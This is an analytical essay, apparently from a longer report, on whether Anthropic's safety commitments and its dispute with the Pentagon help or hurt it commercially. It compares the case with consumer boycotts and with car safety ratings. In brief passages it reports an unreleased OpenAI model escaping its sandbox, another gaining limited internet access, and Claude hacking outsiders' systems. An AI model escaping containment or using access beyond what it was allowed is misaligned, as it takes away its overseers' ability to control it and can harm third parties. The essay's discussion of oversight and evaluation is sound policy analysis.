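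The median stance reached only 3% of consumers, which would mean a rise in revenue of less than 0.4% in the first month. But up to 44% of adults in Morning Consult's poll had heard more than a little about the Pentagon dispute, and at 44% the average rise in revenue would be about 5% (3% × 44/25). The two measures of awareness differ, and Claude was growing much faster than a typical company in the study. Even so, a 5% rise that fades within months is a more cautious starting point than a doubling of downloads in one weekend.

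The 3% average may be too optimistic for a company that cannot choose when its stance becomes a public fight. The Pentagon made that decision for the limits Anthropic had chosen. The companies in the study tended to take stances that their customers already agreed with. Conway and Boxell also cite a study of Walmart's support for tighter gun control, which found that visits to its stores fell overall.

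### #DeleteUber and Lyft

Ride-hailing in 2017 is probably the closest match to the competition between ChatGPT and Claude. That January, taxi drivers stopped serving New York's JFK airport in solidarity with protests against Trump's travel ban. Uber kept operating, critics accused it of breaking the strike, and people began posting that they had deleted its app. Its smaller rival Lyft also kept operating, as KQED points out, but it pledged $1 million to the American Civil Liberties Union and presented itself as the more principled company.

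Uber lost 200,000 American customers in one weekend during a boycott, according to card data from Bloomberg Second Measure (2017). Its US sales recovered by March, and its worldwide revenue roughly doubled that year. But the market was growing, so sales alone were a poor measure of the boycott's effect. Uber's share of US sales fell from 83% to 73% in the year to September. ChatGPT has likewise kept growing while losing share.

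Lyft's gain had not faded by September 2017. The share of riders who used only Lyft rose from about 13% in December 2016 to nearly 17% in March 2017 and 19% in September. Roughly two-thirds of that increase came in the first three months, which include the boycott.

How much of this the boycott caused is much less certain. Uber's share had already fallen from over 90% in early 2014 to about three-quarters in January 2017, according to data from the analytics firm 1010data in International Business Times. That is about 5 percentage points a year, so the earlier trend could account for half of the 10-point fall that Bloomberg Second Measure found. In February a former engineer accused Uber of tolerating sexual harassment, and more scandals followed until its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned in June. Lyft was also expanding into new cities. But Lyft's gains were especially large in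 liberal places such as San Francisco and Austin, which suggests that values played some part.

1010data found that 55% of the people who joined Lyft after the boycott came from Uber, and that 81% of those had left Uber for good. But the data seem to cover only the first month or so, which is a short time to judge whether customers have left permanently. Still, Uber never regained the market share it lost. Its US share was 67% in February 2019, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by the blogger Donnelly, although by then heavy discounting by competitors was also hurting it.

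Consumers can switch between chatbots as easily as between ride-hailing apps, and many find the leading chatbots about as interchangeable. But Uber's repeated scandals gave people new reasons to leave each month, whereas OpenAI amended its unpopular Pentagon agreement within days. If Lyft kept its new riders because Uber stayed in trouble, Claude will probably keep a smaller share of the people it gained from ChatGPT.

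### From WhatsApp to Signal

In January 2021 the messaging app WhatsApp told its users to accept a new privacy policy or eventually lose features. Many feared that WhatsApp would share more of their data with its owner, Facebook. *WhatsApp Rivals See Nearly 1,200% Growth Ahead of Privacy Policy Deadline* (Chan, 2021) reports that Signal, a rival run by a nonprofit and known for strong privacy, had 50.6 million installs that month, up from 992,000 a year earlier. Telegram, a larger rival, gained 25 million users in 72 hours, according to S&P Global (2021).

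| App | Installs in January 2021 | Installs in April 2021 | Installs in April 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | 50.6 million | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| Telegram | 63.5 million | 26.2 million | 27 million |

By April, Telegram was back to normal. Signal was still getting twice as many new users as a year earlier, but its installs had fallen 94% from January. Signal later lost a large part of the daily users it had gained, according to Statista. ThePrint reported that in a sample of 5.5 million Indian phones, Signal's daily users more than tripled within about a week, while the average time they spent in the app fell from 20 minutes to under 8. Many of the newcomers had apparently installed Signal and then found few people there to talk to.

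Griggio, Nouwens and Klokmose found that 26% of the WhatsApp users they studied wanted to switch because of the new policy, according to Aarhus University's summary, *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* Only a quarter of those who wanted to switch did so, and only 0.5% of all the users studied uninstalled WhatsApp. The main obstacle was that a messaging app is useless unless one's friends and family use it too.

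Unlike people switching messaging apps, ChatGPT users can leave without persuading anyone else to leave, so Claude should have kept a larger share of its new users than Signal did. Switching is harder at work, where a team may share projects and a firm may have built tools around one model. The Signal case is more useful as a warning against treating downloads as a measure of competitive success. January 2021 accounts for nearly a quarter of the 218 million downloads that Sensor Tower counted for Signal between its launch in 2014 and early 2025, yet the month did not make Signal a serious threat to WhatsApp.

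Millions of people now knew Signal as the private alternative, a gain that download counts from 2021 don't measure. The app was growing again in 2025, when news coverage of it increased. A reputation for principle may bring in few customers in normal times and more whenever a new controversy reminds people of it.

### Safety as a selling point in cars

These cases all lasted a few years at most and concerned politics or privacy. Car companies have sold physical safety for 70 years. For its 1956 models, Ford advertised a safety package called Lifeguard Design. A recessed steering wheel and stronger door latches were standard, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

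The sales figures are more ambiguous than the quip suggests. Chevrolet's lead in new registrations grew from about 67,000 cars in 1955 to about 190,000 in 1956. But Ford's production fell only 3% between the 1955 and 1956 models, while Chevrolet's fell 8%, so Ford gained ground by that measure. The market had also shrunk after a record year, and Ford cut back its safety advertising before the model year ended. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later argued that General Motors, which owned Chevrolet, had pressed Ford to drop the campaign. Nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold with ordinary advertising, so we can't conclude from the episode that safety hurt sales.

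Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design. This gave up a product advantage, but Volvo has been known for safety ever since. It still sells only about 1% of the world's cars. Some buyers evidently choose a car largely for its safety, but most care more about other things once every car is reasonably safe.

For years buyers had to rely largely on what manufacturers told them. In 1990 a Volvo commercial showed a monster truck crushing a row of cars and leaving only the Volvo intact. The production crew had secretly reinforced the Volvo, and the company had to withdraw the commercial. Even a company that deserves its reputation can be tempted to exaggerate, which is one reason to want independent tests.

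The US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979, and a European program, Euro NCAP, followed in 1997. In its first round, Euro NCAP gave one star to the Rover 100, a small British car. Sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making the car before the end of the year. This is the best-known example of a rating changing sales, but the car's design dated from 1980 and it was near the end of its production anyway. The usual effect of a rating is hard to measure, because manufacturers often improve a car's score by redesigning it, and a redesigned car tends to sell better whatever its score.

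A good test result does not guarantee sales either. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a harder test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, only a Volvo and an Acura earned the top rating, while models from Mercedes, Audi and Lexus did poorly. The result supported Volvo's reputation for safety, but its US sales fell from about 68,000 in 2012 to about 56,000 in 2014, when much of its range was getting old.

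Standards and ratings also made cars more alike in safety. US law required seat belts in new cars from 1968, so manufacturers could no longer attract buyers just by fitting them. By the late 2000s nearly all new cars earned four or five stars out of five in the government's frontal crash test, and regulators made the ratings stricter. Drivers benefited, but a high score no longer set a car apart. To keep its advantage, a company had to be ready for new tests before they were introduced, as Volvo was in 2012.

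As with cars, independent AI ratings would probably help careful companies at first, by exposing rivals that do badly, and then help them less as the rivals improved. But crash ratings mostly measure how well a car protects the people inside it, so the car market is a better guide to demand for reliable answers than to demand for safeguards against biological weapons.

### How closely these markets resemble AI

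| Market | Can buyers see the harm? | Agreed tests | Switching | Retaliation by a government buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food and beer | The product did no harm; buyers objected to a message | Not relevant | Very easy | None |
| Ride-hailing | The company's conduct was public | None | Very easy | None |
| Messaging | Hardly, since data use is hidden | Few | Hard, because contacts have to move too | None |
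| Cars | Yes, after a crash | Yes, since 1979 | Slow, because people keep cars for years | None |
| AI models | Errors, yes; misuse by other people, hardly | Few, and companies run many of their own | Easy for consumers, harder for firms | Yes |

AI safety is a credence good, meaning buyers can't readily judge it even after using the product, so they learn about a company's commitments mainly from the news, as Goya's and Uber's customers did. Attention to the news fades, whereas crashes and published ratings kept reminding people of car safety.

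The last column may matter most. None of these companies had a large government customer that punished it for its stance, and Trump's attention helped Goya. The gains in these studies therefore don't include the losses from this kind of punishment, which Anthropic has had to bear. A supply-chain risk designation also stays in force until an official or a court removes it, whereas customers' enthusiasm fades within weeks or months.

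In an invented example, a refusal brings in an extra $30 million in the first month, and this monthly gain halves every three months, for an eventual total of about $145 million. If retaliation costs a steady $5 million a month, total losses overtake total gains after about 29 months. A study that stopped after one year would show a net gain.

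## Whether safety commitments last long enough to set a product apart

A safety commitment can keep winning customers for years only if the company keeps it, rivals don't copy it, and buyers can check it. Few AI commitments have met all three conditions for long. Anthropic's best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, lasted 29 months. Rivals have matched several of Anthropic's other practices, in one case within about a month. Its two limits on military use are still in place and still unusual, but outsiders have almost no way to check how a military uses a model.

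### The promise to pause

Anthropic modeled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the rules for laboratories that handle germs, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous material. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The one exception it described was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward a catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

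Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

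| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards for a more dangerous model are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain cases that depend on competitors |
| Dangerous models from rivals | No excuse for treating Anthropic's own model as less dangerous | Can be part of the case for going ahead |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic defines them before it trains such models | Public goals that are not "hard commitments" |
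| Public reporting | Test results where possible | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or if all its close competitors have stronger safeguards than it does. Neither condition is met when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when a delay would lose Anthropic the most business. But the reporting rules became stricter.

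The company's main reason was that one careful developer cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others kept going, the least careful companies would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. One company might also be unable to build some safeguards for future models without government help.

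Anthropic had already rejected much the same excuse about competition in 2023. In a footnote to that year's policy, it wrote that dangerous models from other companies would not make its own acceptable, though the footnote was about how to classify a model, not when to pause. Anthropic also conceded in 2026 that no careful developer had yet had to pause while its rivals raced ahead, so it gave up its promise to pause before it had faced that choice.

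Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

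In Anthropic's favor, the policy had always allowed amendments with the board's approval, and the company announced this one openly, so buyers at least got notice. It could instead have kept the promise on paper and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would never have to pause. But if a company can amend a promise once keeping it looks likely to hurt the business, the promise protects buyers mainly while that risk is low. The policy has also become hard to follow, since Anthropic published three more versions by the end of May.

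### Why the military limits survived

The new policy took effect the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Two days later, Amodei refused to drop the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The argument about competitors applied to those limits too, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else, as it soon did. That argument alone therefore can't explain why Anthropic dropped one commitment and kept the other.

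Cost explains part of the difference. If a three-month pause had held Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at its first-quarter level, revenue would have been $4.7 billion instead of $11.6 billion. That loss of nearly $7 billion is about 70 times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. This overstates the cost of a pause, because existing models would have kept gaining customers. The refusal could also have cost billions, since Hegseth had already threatened the designation.

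A better explanation may be that a company can turn away a customer and still build the next model. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei argues that Anthropic can influence the industry only from the frontier. A company that believes this should be more willing to lose a customer than its place at the frontier.

Anthropic has delayed products even when no binding promise required it. Amodei said the company first had Mythos-class models in February and did not release them generally until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready. He estimated that the delay probably gave up much of a several-month lead. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic was more cautious here than its written policy required, but a customer could not have counted on that.

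### Google's weapons pledge

Limits on military use can disappear too, as Google's did. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would let the contract expire in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

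The pledge cost Google little at first. Maven was a small contract, although managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, according to leaked emails. In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some required certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

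Google kept selling other services to the military, and in December 2022 it won a share of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. That summer Google won one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI agreements.

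The pledge lasted six years and eight months, much longer than Anthropic's promise to pause. Under Klein and Leffler's condition, the gain from breaking the pledge had grown by 2025, because the Pentagon was buying far more AI and competitors were entering the market. OpenAI, for example, had removed its own ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024.

Employees had pushed Google into the pledge, and there is no good evidence that adopting or removing it changed what customers bought. If military demand keeps growing, Anthropic's two limits will also become more expensive to keep.

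### What rivals have copied

Anthropic's competitors have copied the commitments that carry little commercial risk and mostly avoided the one that led to a fight with the government.

| Commitment | Anthropic | Rivals | Does it still set Anthropic apart? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A published safety framework | Since September 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have one | No |
| Pausing training | Promised in 2023, made conditional in 2026 | OpenAI paused some training in August and September 2026 | No |
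| Evaluators inside the company | Since October 2026 | OpenAI followed in November | Barely |
| Strict biology safeguards | Since May 2025 | Some use similar filters | Yes, but it can put buyers off |
| Military limits that go beyond the law | Two remain | OpenAI's limits mostly follow the law, and Google dropped its pledge | Yes |

Governments have helped safety frameworks spread. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once a law requires large developers to publish a framework, customers can infer little about a company's character from the fact that it has one.

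Claude's biology safeguards are still stricter than most, but Amodei says that biologists joke about them and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Claude. So the safeguards are probably losing Anthropic some customers.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in one respect, by publicly pausing training. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 the company could not rule out that its coming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and paused some work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment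 meant to contain it.

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. On 28 August, ten days after the announcement, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Fortune (2026). This is consistent with the pause if the new model was at an earlier stage of training, but the pause didn't stop OpenAI from working on its next product.

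OpenAI then began a broader pause, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

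In November, OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

These pauses are better evidence than a promise because OpenAI gave up working time. But they lasted days or weeks and came after things had gone wrong, so they are weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop to prevent an incident than that it would stop after one. Customers could keep using OpenAI's existing models throughout, so they had little reason to notice.

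Anthropic and OpenAI have also both moved toward relying on arguments that the risk is low enough. Anthropic made its policy more flexible by replacing fixed lists of required safeguards with such arguments, while OpenAI added them as a further requirement before training continues. A buyer comparing the two companies' documents would find them more alike in late 2026 than in 2023.

### Copying as the goal

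When competitors copy a safety commitment, it loses its commercial advantage, but such copying is also the aim of Anthropic's "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice, and that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. By his account, then, the pressure comes mainly from competition for staff. A commitment could therefore be worth making even if no customer paid for it, because it would help Anthropic hire the people who build its products.

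A safety commitment adds much less to sales if competitors copy it quickly. Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, on 15 October 2026. OpenAI announced similar arrangements about a month later. A premium of $1 billion a year would be worth about $83 million if it lasted one month, and $1.4 billion if it lasted the 17 months that Meta took to publish its framework. Anthropic's example may not fully explain OpenAI's decision, since a White House accord had also encouraged embedded evaluators.

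Both companies now want rules that would bind everyone. Amodei's essay proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how capable models can become before developers show that their safeguards are adequate (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It also said that its own pause has competitive drawbacks. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). If such rules pass, the practices they cover will stop being a reason to choose one company over another.

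The military limits are harder to copy, because a rival that adopted them would risk the same designation. That threat helps keep Anthropic's position distinctive, which preserves whatever it earns from customers who approve of the limits. But those customers would have to understand how Anthropic's limits differ from OpenAI's, which may be hard because both companies mention surveillance and autonomous weapons.

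### What outside evaluators can find

Embedded evaluators are the most promising check so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has six staff members with employee-like access to Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR and three other organizations work within an agreed scope at OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

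Their access has already given buyers information they could not have found in Anthropic's own publications. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. It also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

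Evaluators can reveal a broken promise about training or testing, but they cannot stop a release. They also cannot check some promises. For example, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts on military systems, so evaluators inside Anthropic could not have seen them either.

The February policy separately requires Anthropic to get a public, external review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has redacted so much that outsiders cannot judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The weak point is that Anthropic's leaders decide whether a model is capable enough and the redactions heavy enough to require a review. Many employees see the full report, though, and could object.

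### Ratings

Few customers will read a long evaluation, so a simple rating might influence more of them. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies, is probably the best-known rating. In July 2025 the panel gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. That December Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, although Anthropic's underlying score was higher.

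The index compares companies on the same questions, unlike the companies' own reports. It could reveal that a company publishes little or has no plan for dangerous capabilities. But it relies heavily on published documents and companies' answers, so a company can raise its grade by writing a better policy. In the equivalent of a crash test, an independent laboratory would attack every company's model in the same way and publish how often the safeguards failed.

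A rating like that would suit some commitments much better than others. A laboratory could measure how often a model helps with banned requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones, but not whether a company would give up a contract or pause training next year.

### Anthropic's governance

Anthropic's legal structure is meant to make its promises last longer. Its status as a public benefit corporation gives it some protection from stockholder lawsuits if it keeps an expensive promise, but does not require it to keep any particular one. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the company's duty to balance profit with its public purpose, so a customer who felt misled would have to rely on other laws.

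The Long-Term Benefit Trust could do more, because it elects a majority of Anthropic's board and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so people without a direct financial stake can replace directors who put sales too far ahead of safety. Fortune reported in October 2026 that on almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote. As a result, outside stockholders cannot easily force Anthropic to keep or drop a commitment.

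None of this prevented the February change. The policy required the board to approve major revisions after consulting the Trust, and one board member publicly defended the new approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast." Because the trustees' discussions are private, a buyer cannot tell whether they agreed that the old promise had become impractical or had too little influence to stop the change. *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes a critic's argument that the Trust and board are weak, opaque and influenced by investors.

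Under the new policy, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. This could prevent managers from using competition as an easy excuse, if the trustees are willing to say no.

Employees may be a better source of information, because they see decisions being made and can talk about them after leaving. Anthropic's current policy bars agreements that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that both were more focused on beating competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). Amodei suggested in an interview that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by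 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using safety branding to appeal to investors, employees and the public. About 430 people had signed by the next evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and the organizers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and people who want AI development to go faster.

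Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out three charges against Anthropic from the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement. The center says Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. It also says the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

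The second charge is right in substance, as the two versions of the policy show. But the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because the company published a long explanation the day the new policy took effect. The lobbying record is more mixed. Anthropic opposed one California bill, and a draft federal bill it shared with Congress would have overridden parts of state law. But Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

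Anthropic had answered similar charges after Coxon's resignation, when a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also said its scaling policy set out when to slow development. The policy still did so, but only in limited cases that depend on competitors, and a reader who remembered the 2023 promise could easily have thought that promise was still in force.

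In October Amodei replied at length to Nathan Calvin's criticisms. According to Mowshowitz, he conceded that Anthropic could have better handled three of the matters Calvin raised, including a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. In a November essay, Amodei added a commitment that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. On his assumption that six more generations could take AI to a critical level, the waiting periods would total only 84 days.

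### Does a reputation for safety make lapses costlier?

A reputation for safety attracts criticism. According to the statement, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but Anthropic draws particular criticism because it presents itself as the safety company. A company that had promised less would have been a less obvious target.

Studies of other industries disagree about whether a good reputation increases or reduces a company's losses after a lapse. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found that carmakers known for quality lost more market share after recalls than other carmakers did. *CSR as Reputation Insurance* (Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that companies with better records of social responsibility lost less stock-market value after recalls. Both findings could be true, because customers may forgive a company known for its good deeds when a product fails,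 but be less forgiving when a company fails at the thing they chose it for.

No public evidence shows that Anthropic has lost many customers because of its lapses. It dropped its promise to pause on 24 February, and four days later Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States. The Pentagon dispute could easily have hidden any loss, but most of the new users had probably never heard of the scaling policy. Anthropic priced its shares on the day the statement came out, when most investors had presumably already decided whether to buy.

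Researchers, recruits and other specialists follow these policies much more closely than customers do, so a weakened promise will probably hurt hiring before it hurts sales. A failure that customers could see, such as an attack carried out with Claude's help or a leak of the data Anthropic keeps to detect misuse, would threaten sales more than a weakened promise. If the car recalls are a good guide, Anthropic would lose more business from such a failure than a rival with a weaker reputation for safety would.

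## How to test the question over months

A jump in sales after a dispute may be the start of a lasting gain or a brief surge, and for the first week or two the figures look much the same. A simple model shows why:

effect after t days = P + T × 2^(−t/h).

P is the lasting part of the effect, T is the temporary part at the start, and h is the half-life, the number of days the temporary part takes to halve.

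Suppose a refusal raises new subscriptions by 50% on the first day. The whole rise could be temporary (P = 0, T = 50), or a fifth of it could last (P = 10, T = 40). In both cases, the temporary part halves every 7 days.

| Days since the refusal | All temporary | Partly lasting | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 7 | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| 28 | 3% | 12.5% | about 9 points |
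| 90 | about 0% | about 10% | 10 points |

A gap of 5 points after a week is too small to see in data as noisy as Claude's downloads, which rose 37% one day and 51% the next. But if normal sales are steady, the temporary rise adds about 5 days of normal sales in total, while the partly lasting one adds about 40 days in the first year.

The lasting part can also be negative. With P = −5 and T = 55, subscriptions again start 50% above normal, but they fall below normal after about 24 days. Real effects may not fade this smoothly. Goya's extra sales vanished within three weeks, while Bud Light's losses lasted most of a year, so a study has to estimate the half-life from the data.

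Early measurements also miss customers who decide slowly. On 17 March, 18 days after Trump's order, Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026) reported that major partners and business customers were not changing their contracts. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, had already posted, "I've seen enough. Anthropic is the new default for businesses." If firms renew contracts once a year on evenly spread dates, only about 5% of the contracts had come up for renewal in those 18 days. The Pentagon was slow as well. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude by October. A study that stops after a month would therefore record consumers' enthusiasm but miss most contract decisions, which makes a commitment look better for business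 than it is.

Waiting also adds error, because nobody knows exactly how fast Claude would have grown without the dispute. Suppose a researcher expects growth of 35% a month and the true figure would have been 40%. After three months the forecast is about 10% too low, an error about as large as the lasting effect in the example. Waiting helps only if the researcher has a comparison group affected by the same outside changes.

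### Consumers: follow the people who joined

Anthropic knows when each account opened and whether its owner pays for it and still uses it. It could group customers by the week they joined, from early February to the end of March 2026, and count how many were still active and still paying after 3, 6 and 12 months.

The people who joined in early March are a mixture, since many would have come anyway. If s is the share who came only because of the dispute, then

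retention of the whole group = (1 − s) × retention of ordinary newcomers + s × retention of the extra newcomers.

Suppose 45% of ordinary newcomers stay for six months and 35% of the March group do. If half the group was extra, 25% of the extra newcomers stayed. If only a quarter was extra, 5% of them stayed. The retention figures are therefore hard to interpret without a good estimate of s, the share of the group that was extra. That estimate has to come from comparing March sign-ups with the number Anthropic would otherwise have expected. A lower retention rate in the March group would not mean the refusal hurt the business, because any extra customer who stays is a gain.

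The main threat to this design is that people had other reasons to join in the same weeks, including advertising and new products. It also misses everyone who avoided Claude because of the refusal. Comparing places can capture both the people who joined because of the refusal and those who stayed away. A researcher could rank metropolitan areas by how often people there searched for news of the dispute in its first week, and test whether paid use of Claude then grew more in the areas with more searches. San Francisco probably had many such searches, but its programmers would have bought Claude Code anyway. The researcher could check for this problem by running the same comparison on January's data. If paid use was already growing faster in the high-search areas in January, the comparison is faulty.

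Comparing customers by their political views gives a sharper test. Publicity might attract people of all views, but if customers are responding to the refusal itself, it should attract those who agree with it and put off those who don't. Conway and Boxell trained a model on data from more than 30 million people who had donated to political and charitable causes, and used it to sort other cardholders into 12 groups by their likely views. In the month a company took a stance, the groups' spending shifted in exactly the order their views predicted, before any adjustment for other changes at the company. If Claude's customers showed the same ordering, values would be the likely cause. A rise of the same size in every group would suggest publicity or the product.

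Their records ended in early 2023, but the card records that Egan and colleagues used run to April 2026 and include each consumer's region, age and income. About 0.5% of the 174 million consumers in the sample, or roughly 870,000 people, paid Anthropic in that month, which is plenty for comparing places. Extending the records to the end of March 2027 would cover all three follow-up dates, although card data leave out free users.

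The three-month check is the cleanest because it comes before the second dispute. Ninety days after Trump's order was 28 May, and the government's order against the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models came on 12 June. *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted* (Caffier, 2026) describes that second order as a surprise de facto ban. Retention measured at six months would reflect both disputes and every model released during those six months.

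### Businesses: compare defense contractors with similar firms

The supply-chain risk designation hit defense contractors harder than other firms, which suits a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among contractors) − (change among similar firms).

If contractors' spending on Claude rose 40% over a year and similar firms' spending rose 60%, the estimated effect would be −20 percentage points, even though contractors spent more than before.

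Ramp (2026) has the best known data for this, covering more than 85,000 American businesses. The government's public contract database, USAspending, lists which firms hold Pentagon contracts. Matching the two would require Ramp's cooperation, because Ramp does not sell its data and publishes only anonymized totals. Anthropic could instead match its own customer list against USAspending, which would also include firms that don't use Ramp.

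The similar firms have to match the contractors in funding as well as size and industry. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* found that the strongest predictor of whether a company uses AI is who funded it. In March 2026, 66% of firms with venture capital backing paid for Claude, compared with 30.6% of all firms. Old machine-parts makers would therefore be a poor comparison for defense startups. One or two heavy users could also distort a comparison of average spending. In September, the top 1% of AI-buying firms spent a median of about $9,570 per employee per month, while the median firm spent $15.70. Counting the firms that still pay after a year, and comparing median spending, would avoid this problem.

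Ramp has come closest to such a test. It reported that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March, the month after the refusal, and concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". But Ramp compared adoption before and after the refusal without a comparison group, and adoption was already speeding up, since the previous month's gain had also been a record. A rise of this size could also hide a severe loss among contractors. If contractors made up 3% of the sample, 30% of them would otherwise have used Claude, and half of those dropped it, total adoption would fall by only 0.45 points.

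Later figures from Ramp show how badly a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Among the firms that use Ramp's tool for tracking AI bills, Anthropic's share of spending was 51.3% in the week ending 25 September 2026, the day the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. Four weeks later it was 60.5%, a rise of 9 points that a simple comparison would attribute to Anthropic's loss in court.

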